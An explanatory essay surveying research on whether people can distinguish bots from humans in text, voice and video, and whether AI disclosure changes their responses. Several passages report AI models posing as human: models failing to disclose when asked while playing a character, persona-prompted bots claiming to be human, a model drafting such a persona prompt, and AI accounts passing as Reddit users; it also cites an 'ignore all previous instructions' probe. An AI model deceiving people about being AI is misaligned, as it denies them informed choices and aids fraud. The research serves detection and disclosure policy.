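# Whether people can tell bots from humans, and whether telling them makes a difference

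## What disclosure is meant to do and how it can fail

A bot is software that converses with people in natural language, by text, voice or video. Text bots are usually called chatbots. Bots answer customer-service lines, sell things, argue for political causes and keep people company, and many converse well enough to pass for human. Disclosure is any way of telling people that they are talking with a bot. Usually the deployer (the company or person running the bot) gives a notice at the start of a conversation or displays one on the screen. A reminder is a notice that the deployer repeats during use. A bot can also disclose on request, by answering truthfully when someone asks whether it is human. Intent disclosure tells people what the bot has been instructed to achieve, as well as that it is a bot.

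Proposals to make disclosure compulsory are older than today's bots. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) modelled his proposal on the British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. His law would require designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. Parliament dropped the red flag requirement in 1896, and Walsh accepted that society might also repeal his proposed law once such systems became normal. Legislators have since taken up the idea in California's bot law and in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

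Disclosure rules rest on a guess about psychology. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), the European law assumes that users who find out a system runs on AI will start to second-guess it. The paper's counterexample is a magic show, where everyone in the audience knows the magic is not real but the effect still works.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of bots often conflate three questions: whether people identify a bot unaided, whether a disclosure reaches and convinces them, and whether knowing changes what they feel, believe or do. An answer to one is poor evidence on the others. People may fail to spot a bot and carry on as before when they find out, or they may spot it from its first sentence and still confide in it.

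Whether disclosure reaches and convinces people gets the least attention, perhaps because it looks like a formality, but some people miss or forget the label. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how source labels affect people's judgment of fallacious arguments, 86.4% of those who saw an AI label could correctly name the source afterwards. A more prominent label does better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Some saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. Of the people with only this label, 97.8% recalled it. But 29.5% of people with no label also said they had seen one, so recall probably overstates how many people took the label in.

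People can also read and remember a disclosure without believing it. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) studied players whose partners were labelled on screen as human or AI, and excluded anyone who could not report the labels correctly at the end. Of the 2,227 remaining players who answered a question about doubt, 204 (9.2%) said they had doubted that the partners labelled as AI really were AI. Their doubts were correct because every player was human, so the figure is an unreliable guide to how many people would disbelieve a true disclosure.

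### The reasons for disclosure

The practical case for disclosure is about preventing harm. People who do not know they are talking to a machine may share sensitive information, trust advice without good grounds, or fall for a fraud, according to *Disclosure by Design* (2026) by Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) on its AI convention gives "avoiding the risk of manipulation and deception" as the main purpose of disclosure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* have similar aims, and add that people who know they are dealing with AI can make informed decisions and judge how far to trust it.

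Fraud is the most vivid of these harms and the one a notice is least able to prevent, because a fraudster will not post one. Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to build models that disclose they are AI when asked, so that a deployer cannot leave disclosure out. In the institute's own tests, models often failed to disclose when instructed to play a human character. Even a model that always answered truthfully would protect only people who thought to ask, and a parent who hears a cloned voice of their child pleading for ransom money is unlikely to ask. Disclosure on request would hinder fraud more indirectly, because the criminal would have to either risk the victim asking or spend effort suppressing the answer.

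A campaign may still manipulate people with a bot that is openly labeled as one, because a label that covers only the bot's identity doesn't reveal its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that this concealed purpose is what makes covert influence objectionable.

Disclosing that advice comes from an AI helps only if it changes people's response in the right direction. Walsh worried that people would credit a machine with human-level abilities it did not have. A notice corrects that mistake only if the word "AI" leads people to a better estimate of how reliable the advice is, and a bot may be more or less reliable on a given question than the person they had imagined. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that the European transparency rules could even deepen users' trust in a system. An experiment in which a notice lowers trust therefore does not by itself show that the notice helped anyone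 judge the advice.

Trust in calls and messages benefits everyone who uses the channel, including people who never meet a bot. Gausen and colleagues warn that people who constantly risk meeting hard-to-detect bots may become suspicious of callers in general, which is tiring and also affects honest human callers. If bots reliably declared themselves, a caller who gave no notice would almost certainly be a person. This works only if nearly all bots comply, and an experiment that compares one labelled conversation with one unlabelled one cannot measure this shared benefit.

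Another argument for disclosure is that people simply have a right to know. An EU expert group included this right in its 2019 guidelines, which tcworld's *Documenting trustworthy AI* quotes: "Users have a right to be informed that they are interacting with AI." Beatrice Marchegiani, in a 2024 essay for an Oxford prize in practical ethics, grounds the right in autonomy, the ability to act according to one's values. Not every false belief damages autonomy, so Marchegiani uses two tests to identify those that do. A belief meets the first if it cuts the link between an action and the intention behind it, as when someone boards a train for Cambridge believing that it goes to Oxford. It meets the second, which comes from the law of informed consent, if a reasonable person in that position would take the missing information into account. A customer who is patient with a help-desk bot to spare the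 feelings of an imagined human employee has a false belief that meets both tests.

Marchegiani cites evidence that people behave differently once they know they are talking to a bot, but the right to know does not depend on that evidence. A patient who would have agreed to an operation anyway was still entitled to hear about its risks. A fact is material if a reasonable person would weigh it, and people can weigh a fact and still decide as they would have done without it. A customer who learns the truth may stay polite out of habit, but no longer for the sake of a person who does not exist. So experiments that find no change in behaviour do not refute a right to know. However, the right supports only a fairly narrow duty to disclose. It is satisfied once a person knows, so a reminder every few hours needs some other justification.

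### Informing and reminding

A notice about a bot could inform people who did not know about the bot or remind people who did. Research on product warnings makes the same distinction. Smith's *On-product Warnings as Reminders* gives informing users as one well-established purpose of a warning, and credits Wogalter and Laughery (2006) with the suggestion that a warning can also remind. A reminder acts as a cue that brings back to mind a hazard the person already knew about.

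For informing, simple arithmetic shows what to expect:

average effect = share who do not know × share of those who receive and believe the notice × change in response that knowing causes in them

Suppose a bot asks people for something, once by phone, where 80% of them take it for human, and once in a chat window, where 2% do. In both cases, nine in ten of the people who did not know receive a notice that it is a bot and believe it. Finding out lowers the share who agree by 30 percentage points.

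| | Phone call | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Do not know it is a bot | 80% | 2% |
| Of these, receive and believe the notice | 90% | 90% |
| Fall in agreement once they know | 30 points | 30 points |
| Average effect of the notice | 21.6 points | 0.54 points |

Among a thousand people on the phone, 720 learn something from the notice and 216 fewer agree, compared with 18 and about five among a thousand people in the chat. All these numbers are invented, and the formula is an aid to reasoning, not a finding. It leaves out people who hang up at the notice before they hear the request, as well as the notice's effect as a reminder. But it shows that a notice with the same effect on everyone who learns from it can look powerful in one setting and useless in another.

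In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labelling a chatbot as AI made no detectable difference to how far it moved people's attitudes, which was 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label. But almost everyone already knew what they were talking to. When asked after the chat, 98–99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said it was an AI chatbot, though a few more people may have started the chat unaware and worked it out on the way. Even if knowing would have wiped out the persuasion entirely in the 2% who were unaware, the average would have dropped by only about a quarter of a point, and the experiment could rule out only effects larger than 3.7 points. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of informing people that they are talking to a bot. It is much better evidence about reminding people who already know, on whom a conspicuous label had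 at most a small effect.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that a banner identifying the chatbot as AI changed none of the perceptions measured, whereas banners warning of its sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree, lowered trust slightly. People who ask an AI system for advice presumably know what it is, but they may not know that it tends to flatter.

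Lawmakers have mostly written their rules as if notices work by informing people. The Council of Europe considers notification unnecessary where the use of AI is obvious from the context. The EU rule has the same exception, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines this as what would be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well-informed, circumspect and observant. Where nearly everyone knows, the first term of the formula is close to zero and the exception leaves few people uninformed. Rules that require repeated reminders for users of companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship, must depend on the effect of reminding people of what they already know. In a chat, a reminder could act on the 98% who know, so even a small effect on each of them could outweigh a large effect on the rest. Repetition may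 also weaken that effect. Gausen and colleagues point to evidence that on-screen indicators become less effective as users get used to them.

### Measuring whether people can tell

The share of people who do not know they are talking to a bot is hard to observe in ordinary life, so researchers ask judges to say which partners are bots. The percentage of correct answers is a misleading score whenever judges lean toward one answer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test on pictures. One AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, caught 96.2% of the AI-generated portraits, against 84.7% for human judges. But it got only 31.8% of the real photographs right, against 85.7% for the humans, because it called most pictures AI. If nine in ten pictures were AI-generated, the model would score about 90% and the humans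 85%. If only half were, the model would score 64% and the humans still 85%.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", separates skill from lean. It needs two numbers: the hit rate, which is the share of bots that judges call bots, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of humans they call bots. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Judges who call 84% of bots and 16% of humans bots have a d′ of about 2. Judges who call 84% of both bots have a d′ of 0, which is chance, however impressive their record on the bots alone. For the portraits, the published percentages work out at a d′ of roughly 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for the humans.

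In conversation, people tend to lean the other way, toward "human". Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*) placed undisclosed bots among the teammates in live group chats, then asked 786 participants whether each teammate was a human or an AI. Participants called the bots AI 31.7% of the time and the humans AI 27.6% of the time. That gives a d′ of 0.117, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When people are this poor at telling the two apart, urging them to be more suspicious would lead them to label more bots as AI, but also more humans, at nearly the same rate.

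Tests may also overstate how well people detect bots in everyday life. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of bots that imitate particular individuals, notes that its judges were told to look for deception, whereas in ordinary contact people assume by default that others are who they claim to be.

### Why the cues are fading

Gausen and colleagues describe four changes that are eroding the cues to whether a partner is a bot or a human. The most familiar is better generation, which has largely removed the stilted phrasing and robotic tone that once gave bots away. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured some of the loss by showing people pairs of written answers, one by a human and one by a model. People's d′ fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they had to pick out the model's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27, still above chance, when they had to pick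 out the human's.

The next change is that bots seem more like people, largely because of the move to voice. Intonation, accent and emotional inflection lead listeners to perceive a person, and Gausen and colleagues cite evidence that this happens even when users know the speaker is artificial. A notice may therefore inform users without changing that reaction. Role-play further complicates disclosure, because users have chosen a bot that acts like a person and may not want reminders that it is artificial, though they may need a straight answer at another moment.

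The last change is that companies now embed bots in ordinary channels. People who open a chatbot's own website know from the address that they will find a bot, but people who ring customer support or answer an unexpected call have historically had good reason to expect a human. A phone call also has no screen where a label could appear.

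## Text conversations: Turing tests from ELIZA to GPT-5

Researchers usually test whether people can identify a bot in text with a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In a Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden partners, called witnesses, and then says who is human. Turing meant the game as a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Researchers can also use it to estimate how many people would mistake a bot for a person if nobody told them it was a bot.

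The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run a series of Turing tests since 2023. The oldest bot they have tested is ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules, though its users still credited it with human qualities. The newest is GPT-5.

### One witness at a time

In the simpler, two-party version of the test, each interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is a human or a bot. Jones and Bergen (2023) ran this version online with the public in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. Their most successful GPT-4 bot passed for human in 49.7% of its games, compared with 66% for human witnesses. In a far larger game by Jannai and colleagues (*Who are you?*), more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time, but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

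Jones and Bergen (2024) then ran a controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people online and randomly assigned each one either to be a human witness or to question one kind of witness for five minutes. Interrogators took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. The experiment included ELIZA as a check, because if interrogators had taken it for human as often as they did GPT-4, the result would have shown only that they were guessing or not paying attention.

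In 2024 people still had a little skill at spotting GPT-4, although its score of 54% was close to chance and the paper's title implies they had none. Interrogators judged real humans to be human 67% of the time, significantly more often than they did GPT-4. That works out at a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.34, compared with about 1.2 for ELIZA. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same work, added a second experiment with students and the newer GPT-4o. The students judged the bot to be human 77% of the time and the humans 71% of the time, so d′ was slightly below zero.

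### A bot and a human side by side

When interrogators judge one witness at a time, comparing a bot's pass rate with 50% doesn't separate their ability to tell bots from humans from their general tendency to answer "human". A three-party test, which is closer to Turing's original design, avoids this problem. The interrogator questions a human and a bot at the same time and must choose which one is human, so a general tendency to answer "human" can't help either witness.

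In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (PNAS, May 2026), Jones and Bergen ran this version with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Interrogators saw a split screen that looked like a messaging app, with one witness on each side, and had five minutes. Each participant played eight rounds, half as the interrogator and half as the human witness. The bots' replies came after a short delay based on their length, so that speed would not give them away. The median game had eight messages.

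The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the bot as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Bot | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

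The 73% for GPT-4.5 is stranger than a score at chance would have been. Interrogators judged the bot, rather than the real person, to be human 73% of the time, so they would have been right that often if they had reversed every verdict. They were detecting a real difference between the witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen attribute this to interrogators' reliance on their own ideas of how humans and AI systems behave, since a bot can fit their idea of a human better than an actual human does. The human witnesses were also at a disadvantage because nobody had told them what sort of character to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as the bot if they too had posed as an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

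The bottom rows help in judging the top ones because they show how often interrogators are wrong even about a bot that most people recognize. Interrogators mistook ELIZA for the human in 23% of games, some of them for considered reasons, such as "I don't think AI would be so rude". Some of the errors against the better bots are presumably of the same kind.

To see whether a conversation longer than five minutes would expose a bot, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online participants, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56% when the models had the persona prompt, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% among online participants to GPT-5's 59% can't be attributed to the extra time, because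 the model also changed. LLaMa, which was in both tests, went from 65% to 56% with online participants, a difference that could easily be chance. More time may help interrogators somewhat, but they did no better than chance against either model in 15 minutes.

### What a persona prompt changes

A persona prompt is an instruction for a model to play a particular human character. The one in these tests described a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the same two models dropped from 73% to 36% and from 56% to 38%.

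Even the bots without a persona had a prompt that explained they were in a Turing test, instructed them to convince the interrogator that they were human, and supplied recent news and other background. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, and Jones and Bergen point out that a model with no prompt would fail trivially, for example by saying that it is an AI. So people who are looking for a bot can usually still recognise one that writes in its default manner. Online participants were less able to do this than students, and did no better than chance against LLaMa without a persona.

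The gap matters for disclosure because whoever deploys a bot can largely decide how many people will know they are talking to one. If a company puts a standard assistant in a chat window, many customers will know what it is with or without a notice. A deployer who wants the bot to pass as human needs only to add a description of a character. The share of people who don't know is therefore likely to be highest where the deployer least wants to post a notice.

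Writing the character once took some human skill. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's news release on the three-party test, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so. A Finnish test suggests that models can now mostly work this out. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told ChatGPT 5.2 that they were organising a Turing test and asked it to suggest a prompt. Its prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, hesitates, forgets details, avoids lists and, if asked, claims to be human. The researchers used this prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

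The bot was expected to fail in Finnish, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. But when 36 judges questioned a human and the bot side by side in May 2026, with no time limit, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. Some of these games lasted more than an hour. With so few judges, the true accuracy could be as high as about two in three, so the result doesn't prove that Finns can't tell bots from humans, but it makes it unlikely that using a smaller language gives people much protection from being fooled.

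A persona can also be a real individual. *Who are you?* built a bot from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on 20 of that author's friends and colleagues. When the choice was between the bot and a friend imitating the author, seven of ten judges picked the bot. When the choice was between the bot and the author, 13 of 20 picked the author. Neither figure differs reliably from chance, and the numbers are too small to settle how good the imitation was. But the judges already knew the author, so they had more to go on than most people have with a stranger online.

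In some recent tests, people do better than chance. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), humans and several AI models talked in groups, and the humans judged correctly 72% of the time. The bots' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', which must have helped, since a bot that hasn't been taught to be brief is easy to spot. The Finnish researchers removed this clue. The models in the Turing Hotel also included small open ones, such as a version of LLaMa with about a fiftieth as many parameters as the one Jones and Bergen used. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time.

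### The cues people miss

When people fail to identify a bot, either its text no longer differs from human text or they don't use the differences that remain. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues distinguishes between these possibilities. It used Strange Stories, a psychological test in which people read a short tale involving, for example, irony or deception and explain why a character acted as they did. The researchers kept only correct explanations, so that judges could not identify an answer by its bad reasoning, and paired each model's answer with a human's answer to the same story. Each of the 3,824 human judges saw one pair. Half of them had to pick out the AI's answer and half the human's.

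| Task | d′ with GPT-4 | d′ with GPT-5 | Correct with GPT-4 | Correct with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 | about 75% | about 65% |
| Pick out the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 | about 71% | about 55% |

The percentages are conversions, and they depend on how the researchers defined d′. Two answers side by side give a judge more to go on than one answer alone, so researchers often divide the d′ from a paired test by √2 to make it comparable with single judgments. Zhao and colleagues did not. For a judge with no preference for the first or second answer, their d′ therefore converts as

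share correct = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The results are approximate, and probably a little low, because the researchers averaged d′ over many pairs with few judges each and used a correction that pulls extreme scores toward zero. To compare the figures with the d′ of 0.117 in the group chats of Yan and colleagues, one has to do the division: 0.27 becomes about 0.19, and 0.77 about 0.54.

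People did better when they were looking for the AI's answer than when they were looking for the human's, and with GPT-5 the difference was about ten percentage points. It is odd that the two rows differ at all, because anyone who has found one answer has also found the other.

To see whether the texts still differed, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on 12 features of the answers, such as length, punctuation, typing errors and repetition. It distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers were therefore closer to the humans', but by much less than the judges' scores would suggest. GPT-4's answers had been recognizable mainly because they were too long. Many judges still treated length as a clue with GPT-5, although its answers were about as long as the humans'. The remaining signs were denser punctuation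 and fewer typing errors.

The comparison with the classifier is a little unfair to the judges, because the classifier learned from labelled answers to the same eight stories, whereas each person saw one pair and never found out whether they were right. The classifier's success shows that the information is in the text, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reader could be expected to find it. GPT-5 did find it without training on labelled pairs, reaching a d′ of about 2 as a judge in both tasks.

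Another limit is that the judges only read, so they could not ask follow-up questions or try to trip the bot up. Reading can produce errors of its own. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), judges who read transcripts of other people's Turing tests took GPT-4 for a human more often than they did the actual humans. On the other hand, nobody had told the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment to imitate a person. The falling scores describe the models' ordinary prose, which is a reason to doubt that default assistants will stay as recognisable as they were in the tests by Jones and Bergen. A persona prompt with instructions to make typing errors and punctuate more loosely could also remove some of the signs that the classifier used.

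In live conversation, too, the cues people use differ from the ones that could identify a bot. Yan and colleagues studied group chats between two humans and a bot. A classifier using only features of the dialogue identified the bot in 95.3% of groups, compared with the third expected from guessing. The bots used fewer function words (small grammatical words like "the" and "of") and a more varied vocabulary. Participants instead wrote about replies that seemed fast, fluent or scripted, and these impressions had little to do with who was a bot.

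The Finnish judges also had a favourite cue, colloquial language, which they cited as a sign of a human in 23 rounds. They were right in two of those, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Slang was a good clue when chatbots all wrote formally, but now a bot set up to pass as human will use it on purpose, and a human in a university study may not. Segersven and Henttonen found that judges did better when they tested for known limitations of language models.

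Interrogators in the three-party test also mostly asked ineffective questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Questions about human experience were among the least effective, though in the 2024 test interrogators who asked them were right 75% of the time. Few interrogators typed nonsense or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but those who did had the best results. These tactics weren't assigned at random, so it may be that more skilled interrogators chose them. Interrogators asked directly whether the witness was human in only 19% of games, even though that was what they had to find out. People who aren't trying to identify a bot presumably ask less often.

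### Whether practice helps

If people are using outdated cues, exposure to chatbots does not reliably teach them better ones. In the public test of 2023, people who had played more games and knew more about language models were more accurate, though skilled players may simply have kept playing. Neither the 2024 experiment nor the three-party test found a benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often. Yan and colleagues found no reliable link between detection and scores on a test of AI literacy. The one encouraging result comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers and relied on punctuation and typing errors more than on length.

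Feedback seems to help people recognize AI text more than exposure does. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4o. About half of the participants learned after each pair whether they had been right. They got no instruction on what to look for, but over 17 pairs they became more accurate and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The participants without feedback made most of their mistakes when they felt most confident.

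Children can apparently learn this in live conversation as well. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had American middle-school pupils play a game in which small teams chatted anonymously with an equal number of bots, each impersonating one of the players, and voted on whom to eliminate. The share of correct votes rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second, even though the bots had more personal information to use by then. The rise was only marginally significant (p = 0.10), but the pupils clearly changed how they played. They began to coordinate their votes and to ask things that only someone in the room could know, such as the colour of the wall. When one pupil asked how many people were in the chat, the bot included the bots in its answer.

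These scores are higher than a stranger would achieve, because every pupil could easily recognise the bot pretending to be them. The tricks also depended on sharing a room, so a customer talking to an agent on a website couldn't use them.

Both training studies used bots that are weak by current standards. GPT-4o without a persona prompt was the easiest bot to identify in the three-party test, and the school game used a smaller version of GPT-4o. It is unknown whether feedback would help people identify GPT-5 with a persona, because Jones and Bergen gave their interrogators none. Outside experiments, people who mistake a bot for a human usually never find out, so they can't learn from the mistake.

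### When nobody has been warned

Jones and Bergen regard their 2024 results as a lower limit on how often bots could deceive people in ordinary life, because the interrogators were trying to spot a bot.

The group chats of Yan and colleagues come closer to ordinary life, because participants worked together on a task, such as a piece of creative writing or an ethical dilemma, and nobody mentioned bots until it was over. When participants then judged who was a bot, their answers were indistinguishable from guessing. They did rate the bots as slightly less human than the human teammates, with averages of 5.10 and 5.40 on a seven-point scale. The difference was reliable, but the impression was too weak to inform their judgments about who was a bot.

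The lack of a warning doesn't seem to explain these poor results, because interrogators who had been warned did no better against bots with a persona. None of these experiments tested the same bot on both warned and unwarned people, so they can't show whether a warning improves people's judgment or only makes them more suspicious.

The best-known case outside a laboratory was on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. For several months up to early 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there from accounts that posed as ordinary users, some with invented life stories, including one as a trauma counsellor. Users learned of this only when the moderators told them in April 2025. According to the researchers' unpublished draft, no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

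This case is suggestive but weak evidence about identification. The researchers were studying persuasion and never asked anyone to judge who was human, and a reader who suspects a bot may just scroll on. There is also no count of how often users suspected the human commenters, so d′ can't be calculated. The case does establish that AI-written comments can circulate for months in a community devoted to careful argument without anyone publicly objecting that they came from a machine.

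### People mistaken for bots

In all of these tests people also took humans for machines. A third of interrogators in the 2024 experiment decided that a real person was a bot. One was 100% confident, because the witness had been slow to reply and "wouldn't tell me a specific place they grew up". Others called human witnesses bots because the witnesses seemed to be forcing a persona, were too informal or lacked personality. Jones and Bergen suspect that such mistakes grow more common as bots improve. Fluent conversation no longer shows that a witness is human, as it did when machines wrote badly.

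These errors do the most harm where bots are rare. Participants in Yan and colleagues' study called 31.7% of bots and 27.6% of humans AI. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 chat partners were bots, people would accuse about 32 of the bots and 248 of the 900 humans. Nearly nine in ten of the accused would be human. Someone who hung up on callers or ignored pleas for help because of such suspicions would mostly be turning away people.

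## Voice and video conversations

People have more cues for spotting a bot in a voice or video call than in a text chat. On the phone, a bot needs a voice that rises, falls and pauses in the right places, and on video it also needs a convincing face. People mostly recognised the spoken bots of 2025, and they recognised the video bots of early 2026 almost immediately. Newer systems are already removing some of these cues.

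### Recorded conversations

*Human or Machine?* tested nine speech-to-speech systems from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These bots listen to speech and answer in speech. Volunteers talked with them in a recording studio for 20 to 60 seconds about everyday topics. Then 397 people played an online game in which they listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

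The researchers made the bots harder to detect. They told many of the bots to play a human role, such as the caller's mother hearing about a bad exam result, and discarded recordings in which a bot revealed what it was. They also evened out the pauses between speakers. Because many of the systems could not yet handle interruptions, the researchers left out many human conversations in which people interrupted each other. Listeners therefore mostly couldn't use slow replies or clumsy turn-taking as cues, but they still did well.

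| Share of judgments that the speaker was human | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 87% | 70% |
| Scripted dialogue, Nari synthetic voice | 38% | not tested |
| Scripted dialogue, Spark synthetic voice | 26% | 37% |
| Live systems, highest | 31% (Kimi) | 23% (GPT-4o) |
| Live systems, average of eight | 20% | 16% |
| Live systems, lowest | 7% (Qwen3) | 10% (ChatGLM) |

Based on these averages, sensitivity (d′) is roughly 2.0 in English and 1.5 in Chinese. Interrogators in the 2024 text test scored only about 0.34 against GPT-4, even though they could ask questions and these listeners could not. The ranking of the systems is much less reliable than the overall gap, because each system's score in each language rests on nine recordings and about 60 judgments. Kimi came first in English but near the bottom in Chinese.

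In the scripted dialogues, text-to-speech software spoke both parts. The researchers supplied natural-sounding scripts with a few "ums", cloned the volunteers' voices, left gaps of about a fifth of a second between turns and added background noise. Listeners judged the scripted speakers to be human 36% of the time, compared with 16% for the live systems. They judged real people to be human far more often than either, so synthetic voices were still a weakness. But the live systems must also have been weak in what they said or in how they fitted their delivery to the conversation, because software that only read a script aloud passed more often.

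### What gives a voice away

To find out what was wrong with the systems, the researchers had 36 graduate students rate recordings on 18 features, each on a scale from machine-like to human-like. The systems came close to people on logical coherence, pronunciation and remembering what had been said. They did badly on rhythm, intonation and stress. They rarely hesitated, hedged or audibly breathed, and their voices conveyed even less emotion than their words.

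They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and their speech sounded like written prose. When a speaker mentioned plans to travel around Korea for five days, a typical reply would be "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

The ratings probably overstate some of these differences. Three experts who knew which speakers were machines later reviewed the ratings and changed 29% of them, by an average of two points on a five-point scale. These changes may have corrected careless ratings, but they may also have moved the scores toward what the experts expected of a machine. The researchers' best evidence that the recordings do differ is that a classifier trained on the ratings sorted new recordings with 96% accuracy, compared with 73% for human listeners.

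Listeners who described themselves as most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, and the least familiar 64.2%. Most of the text experiments found no such advantage. Perhaps regular users recognised the products' gushing tone or stock voices. If they relied on the stock voices, their experience wouldn't help with an unfamiliar one. But familiarity wasn't assigned at random, and younger listeners also did better, so we can't attribute the whole gap to experience with AI.

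### The scam-call study

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, found that listeners were much worse at telling synthetic voices from human ones. They wrote four openings for scam calls, such as a warning from a bank or news of a lottery win. Two synthetic voices and two American men each read half of the scripts, once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two people heard all the clips and answered "AI", "human" or "uncertain" for each. They were right 37.5% of the time, and their average d′ was about zero.

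These two results look inconsistent, because a d′ of zero normally goes with 50% correct. The explanation is the third answer, since Bhatti and colleagues counted "uncertain" as wrong. Suppose listeners answer "AI" equally often for both kinds of clip, in a share *p* of cases, and answer "uncertain" for a share *u* of the human clips. Then

share correct = [*p* + (1 − *p* − *u*)] / 2 = (1 − *u*) / 2

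This equals 37.5% when *u* is 25%. The published answers for each clip are compatible with that figure, and they imply that people who gave a definite answer were right between 42% and 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Someone choosing at random among all three answers would score 33%, but Bhatti and colleagues compared the overall score with 50% and described their participants as reliably worse than random guessing.

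So the study suggests little more than that these listeners could hardly tell these human and synthetic voices apart. Its statistical test treated the 352 answers as independent, although they came from 22 people whose scores ranged from 2 to 14 out of 16. The small number of voices is a bigger limitation, because a different pair of synthetic voices or two livelier human readers could have produced a very different result.

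Listeners said they took fillers, pauses and audible breathing as signs of a human, and smooth or monotonous speech as a sign of AI. But the researchers had written the same "uhs" and "ums" into the scripts for both kinds of speaker, so fillers could not have helped listeners tell them apart. One listener called a clip AI because they were sure that bank would use an automated voice. The nine or so participants who had attended cybersecurity training got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, about as many as everyone else.

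### Why clips are harder than conversations

A synthetic voice in a scripted clip avoids most of the problems that live systems had. A person has already chosen the words, including the hesitations. The voice doesn't have to respond to anyone, so it can't reply late, flatter the caller or misjudge the mood.

Reading from a script also makes people sound less human. The two men in the scam-call study were reading aloud, including the "ums", and most listeners who heard one of them play the urgent bank caller thought he was AI. Since scripts make AI voices sound more human too, the two are harder to tell apart in clips like these.

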